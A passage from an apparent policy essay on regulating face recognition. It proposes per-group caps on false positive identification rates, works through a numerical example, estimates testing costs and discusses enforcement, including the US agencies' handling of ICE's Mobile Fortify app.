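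The Act treats general-purpose models differently because nobody can list everything they might do, so intended purpose gives a regulator little to work with. A face recognition model does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model. It only compares faces, so its uses are easier to foresee. Even so, incident reports would help with face recognition, because a vendor with a hundred customers could see patterns that each customer misses. The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, which will cover remote identification but not verification.

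Capability has proved hard to measure, even where the law relies on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys proposals to replace or supplement the count of calculations used in training. One, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, would classify general-purpose models by their performance in four cognitive domains. The survey raises the concern that a model's abilities increasingly depend on computing done after training, when people use the model. Face recognition has had a similar problem from the start, because the gallery is added after the model is finished.

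*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes on the most advanced AI should cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. The proposal doesn't concern face recognition, and copying it would put the duties on firms such as NEC, which do not decide whose faces ICE scans. Applying the idea to operators has some appeal, though, because an agency with 1.2 billion face images poses much the same risk whether it calls its current app verification or identification.

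### Rules on the operating conditions

If task labels don't account for the gallery and threshold, and model tests can't set them, a law could regulate them directly. According to NIST, operators usually set the threshold to reach a target false positive identification rate (FPIR), either for security or to limit the number of candidates that staff must review. A law could make that target a public limit. It would need to cap expected false positives for each demographic group and require a declaration of the gallery and threshold, with a new test when either changes.

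Suppose a town's cameras scan 100,000 people a month, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. Both groups have 5,000 entries on the watchlist, and the software never confuses members of different groups. The law allows an FPIR of at most 1 in 100,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FMR within the group | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| FPIR | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| False alerts a month | 0.45 | 0.5 |

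Overall, the system produces 0.95 false alerts per 100,000 people, just inside the limit. Group B's rate is five times the limit, so the system would fail if the limit applied to each group separately. The police could then comply by raising the threshold until group B's FMR fell to 1 in 500 million, by cutting group B's watchlist entries to 1,000, or by buying a fairer algorithm. If they later doubled the watchlist for both groups and changed nothing else, both rates would double and the whole system would need to be reassessed.

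A ceiling of this kind would apply to ID.me's duplicate check and to Mobile Fortify whatever their owners called them, and a boarding gate with 420 passengers would easily meet it. Verification would need its own limit, a maximum false match rate among people of the same demographic group, because a search measure reflects little of the risk from impostors who choose their victims.

The task still matters when setting the limit on false matches, because the law can tolerate far more of them when the result is a free drink for a gambler than when it is an arrest. Lawmakers would also have to choose between a fixed limit and a general duty to keep false matches as low as practicable. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper about regulating the most advanced AI, treats this as a choice about how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it. Inspectors can easily check a fixed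 limit, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. A general duty adapts to those improvements but leads to long arguments over what is practicable.

#### What the rules would cost

Testing is the largest burden. To show with reasonable confidence that a group's false positive identification rate is below 1 in 100,000, a laboratory needs about 300,000 searches for unenrolled people from that group without a single false positive. Testing six groups would take 1.8 million searches. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 such searches in its test of the police software, and even NIST's demographic test of one-to-many search has only about 107,000 probe photographs per group.

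Where the plain formula holds, a laboratory can save effort by testing against a gallery ten times larger and dividing the result by ten, but this doesn't work with score normalisation. In either case, most of the available photographs are better quality than those from a street camera.

Small operators could not afford to do their own testing, but the supplier could test the system once and certify a maximum gallery size and a minimum threshold, as a lift maker certifies a maximum load. This would also help the Metropolitan Police, which draws up a new watchlist for each deployment and could not feasibly test every one. If the system were approved for lists of up to, say, 20,000 people with a stated make-up, the force could change the names freely. A software update would require a new test.

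Operators would also have to estimate the sex, age and ethnicity of the people in their galleries and crowds, which means handling more sensitive data. Stricter thresholds would miss more wanted and missing people. When British police raised their threshold, forces objected within weeks to the loss of leads. A legal ceiling would have prevented them from returning to the lower threshold. Whether that would have been a benefit or a harm depends on how many of those leads were correct.

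An FPIR ceiling doesn't work for investigative searches that use no threshold, because every search returns somebody. For these searches, the law could limit the length of the candidate list and require police forces to test their reviewers with searches for people known to be absent from the database.

The ceiling on false positives also does not account for the base rate, the share of people scanned who are on the watchlist. The British Transport Police trial scanned more than 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, yet it would probably have passed. An accurate scan of a political demonstration would also pass. Limits on false positives would therefore have to be combined with restrictions on where and why police may search, such as those in Article 5 of the AI Act.

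#### Who could enforce them

Enforcers need to know who controls each setting. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the legal term "AI model" cover only the trained parameters and their architecture, and that definitions make clear who is responsible and which modifications trigger duties. On that view, the gallery and threshold are part of the system, and their owner should be responsible for them.

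Responsibility for Mobile Fortify is split between two agencies. ICE officers decide whom to scan, while the matching happens in CBP's systems. According to DHS, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP owns and operates with NEC as its vendor. A rule on operating conditions would have to make one agency responsible for both the scanning and the matching.

Britain is closest to having the institutions these rules would need. The National Physical Laboratory can run the tests, and the watchdog that the Home Office plans to create could receive the declarations, including thresholds that police refuse to publish. In the EU, the national authorities that will check high-risk systems could do the same. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against shops, as it did with Rite Aid, while NIST has the expertise to test systems but no enforcement power.

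US federal agencies largely regulate their own use of AI. A White House memo requires them to take extra care with "high-impact" uses, which normally include law enforcement and biometric uses, but agency officials may decide that a particular use does not qualify. FedScoop reported in *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security had decided this for 46 of its active uses and had accepted 51 others as high-impact.

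Mobile Fortify was among the 51, but eight months after officers began using it, ICE had not finished its impact assessment, its monitoring protocols or a way for people to appeal. The memo required agencies to stop any high-impact use that still did not meet its requirements in April 2026, though ICE may have completed the work by then. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that officers were scanning faces on the street with the app, and quoted Nate Wessler of the ACLU, who called the privacy document for the local police version "embarrassingly cursory". Illinois and Chicago have sued the department over Mobile Fortify, and several senators have asked ICE to stop using it and to explain how it tested the app's accuracy.
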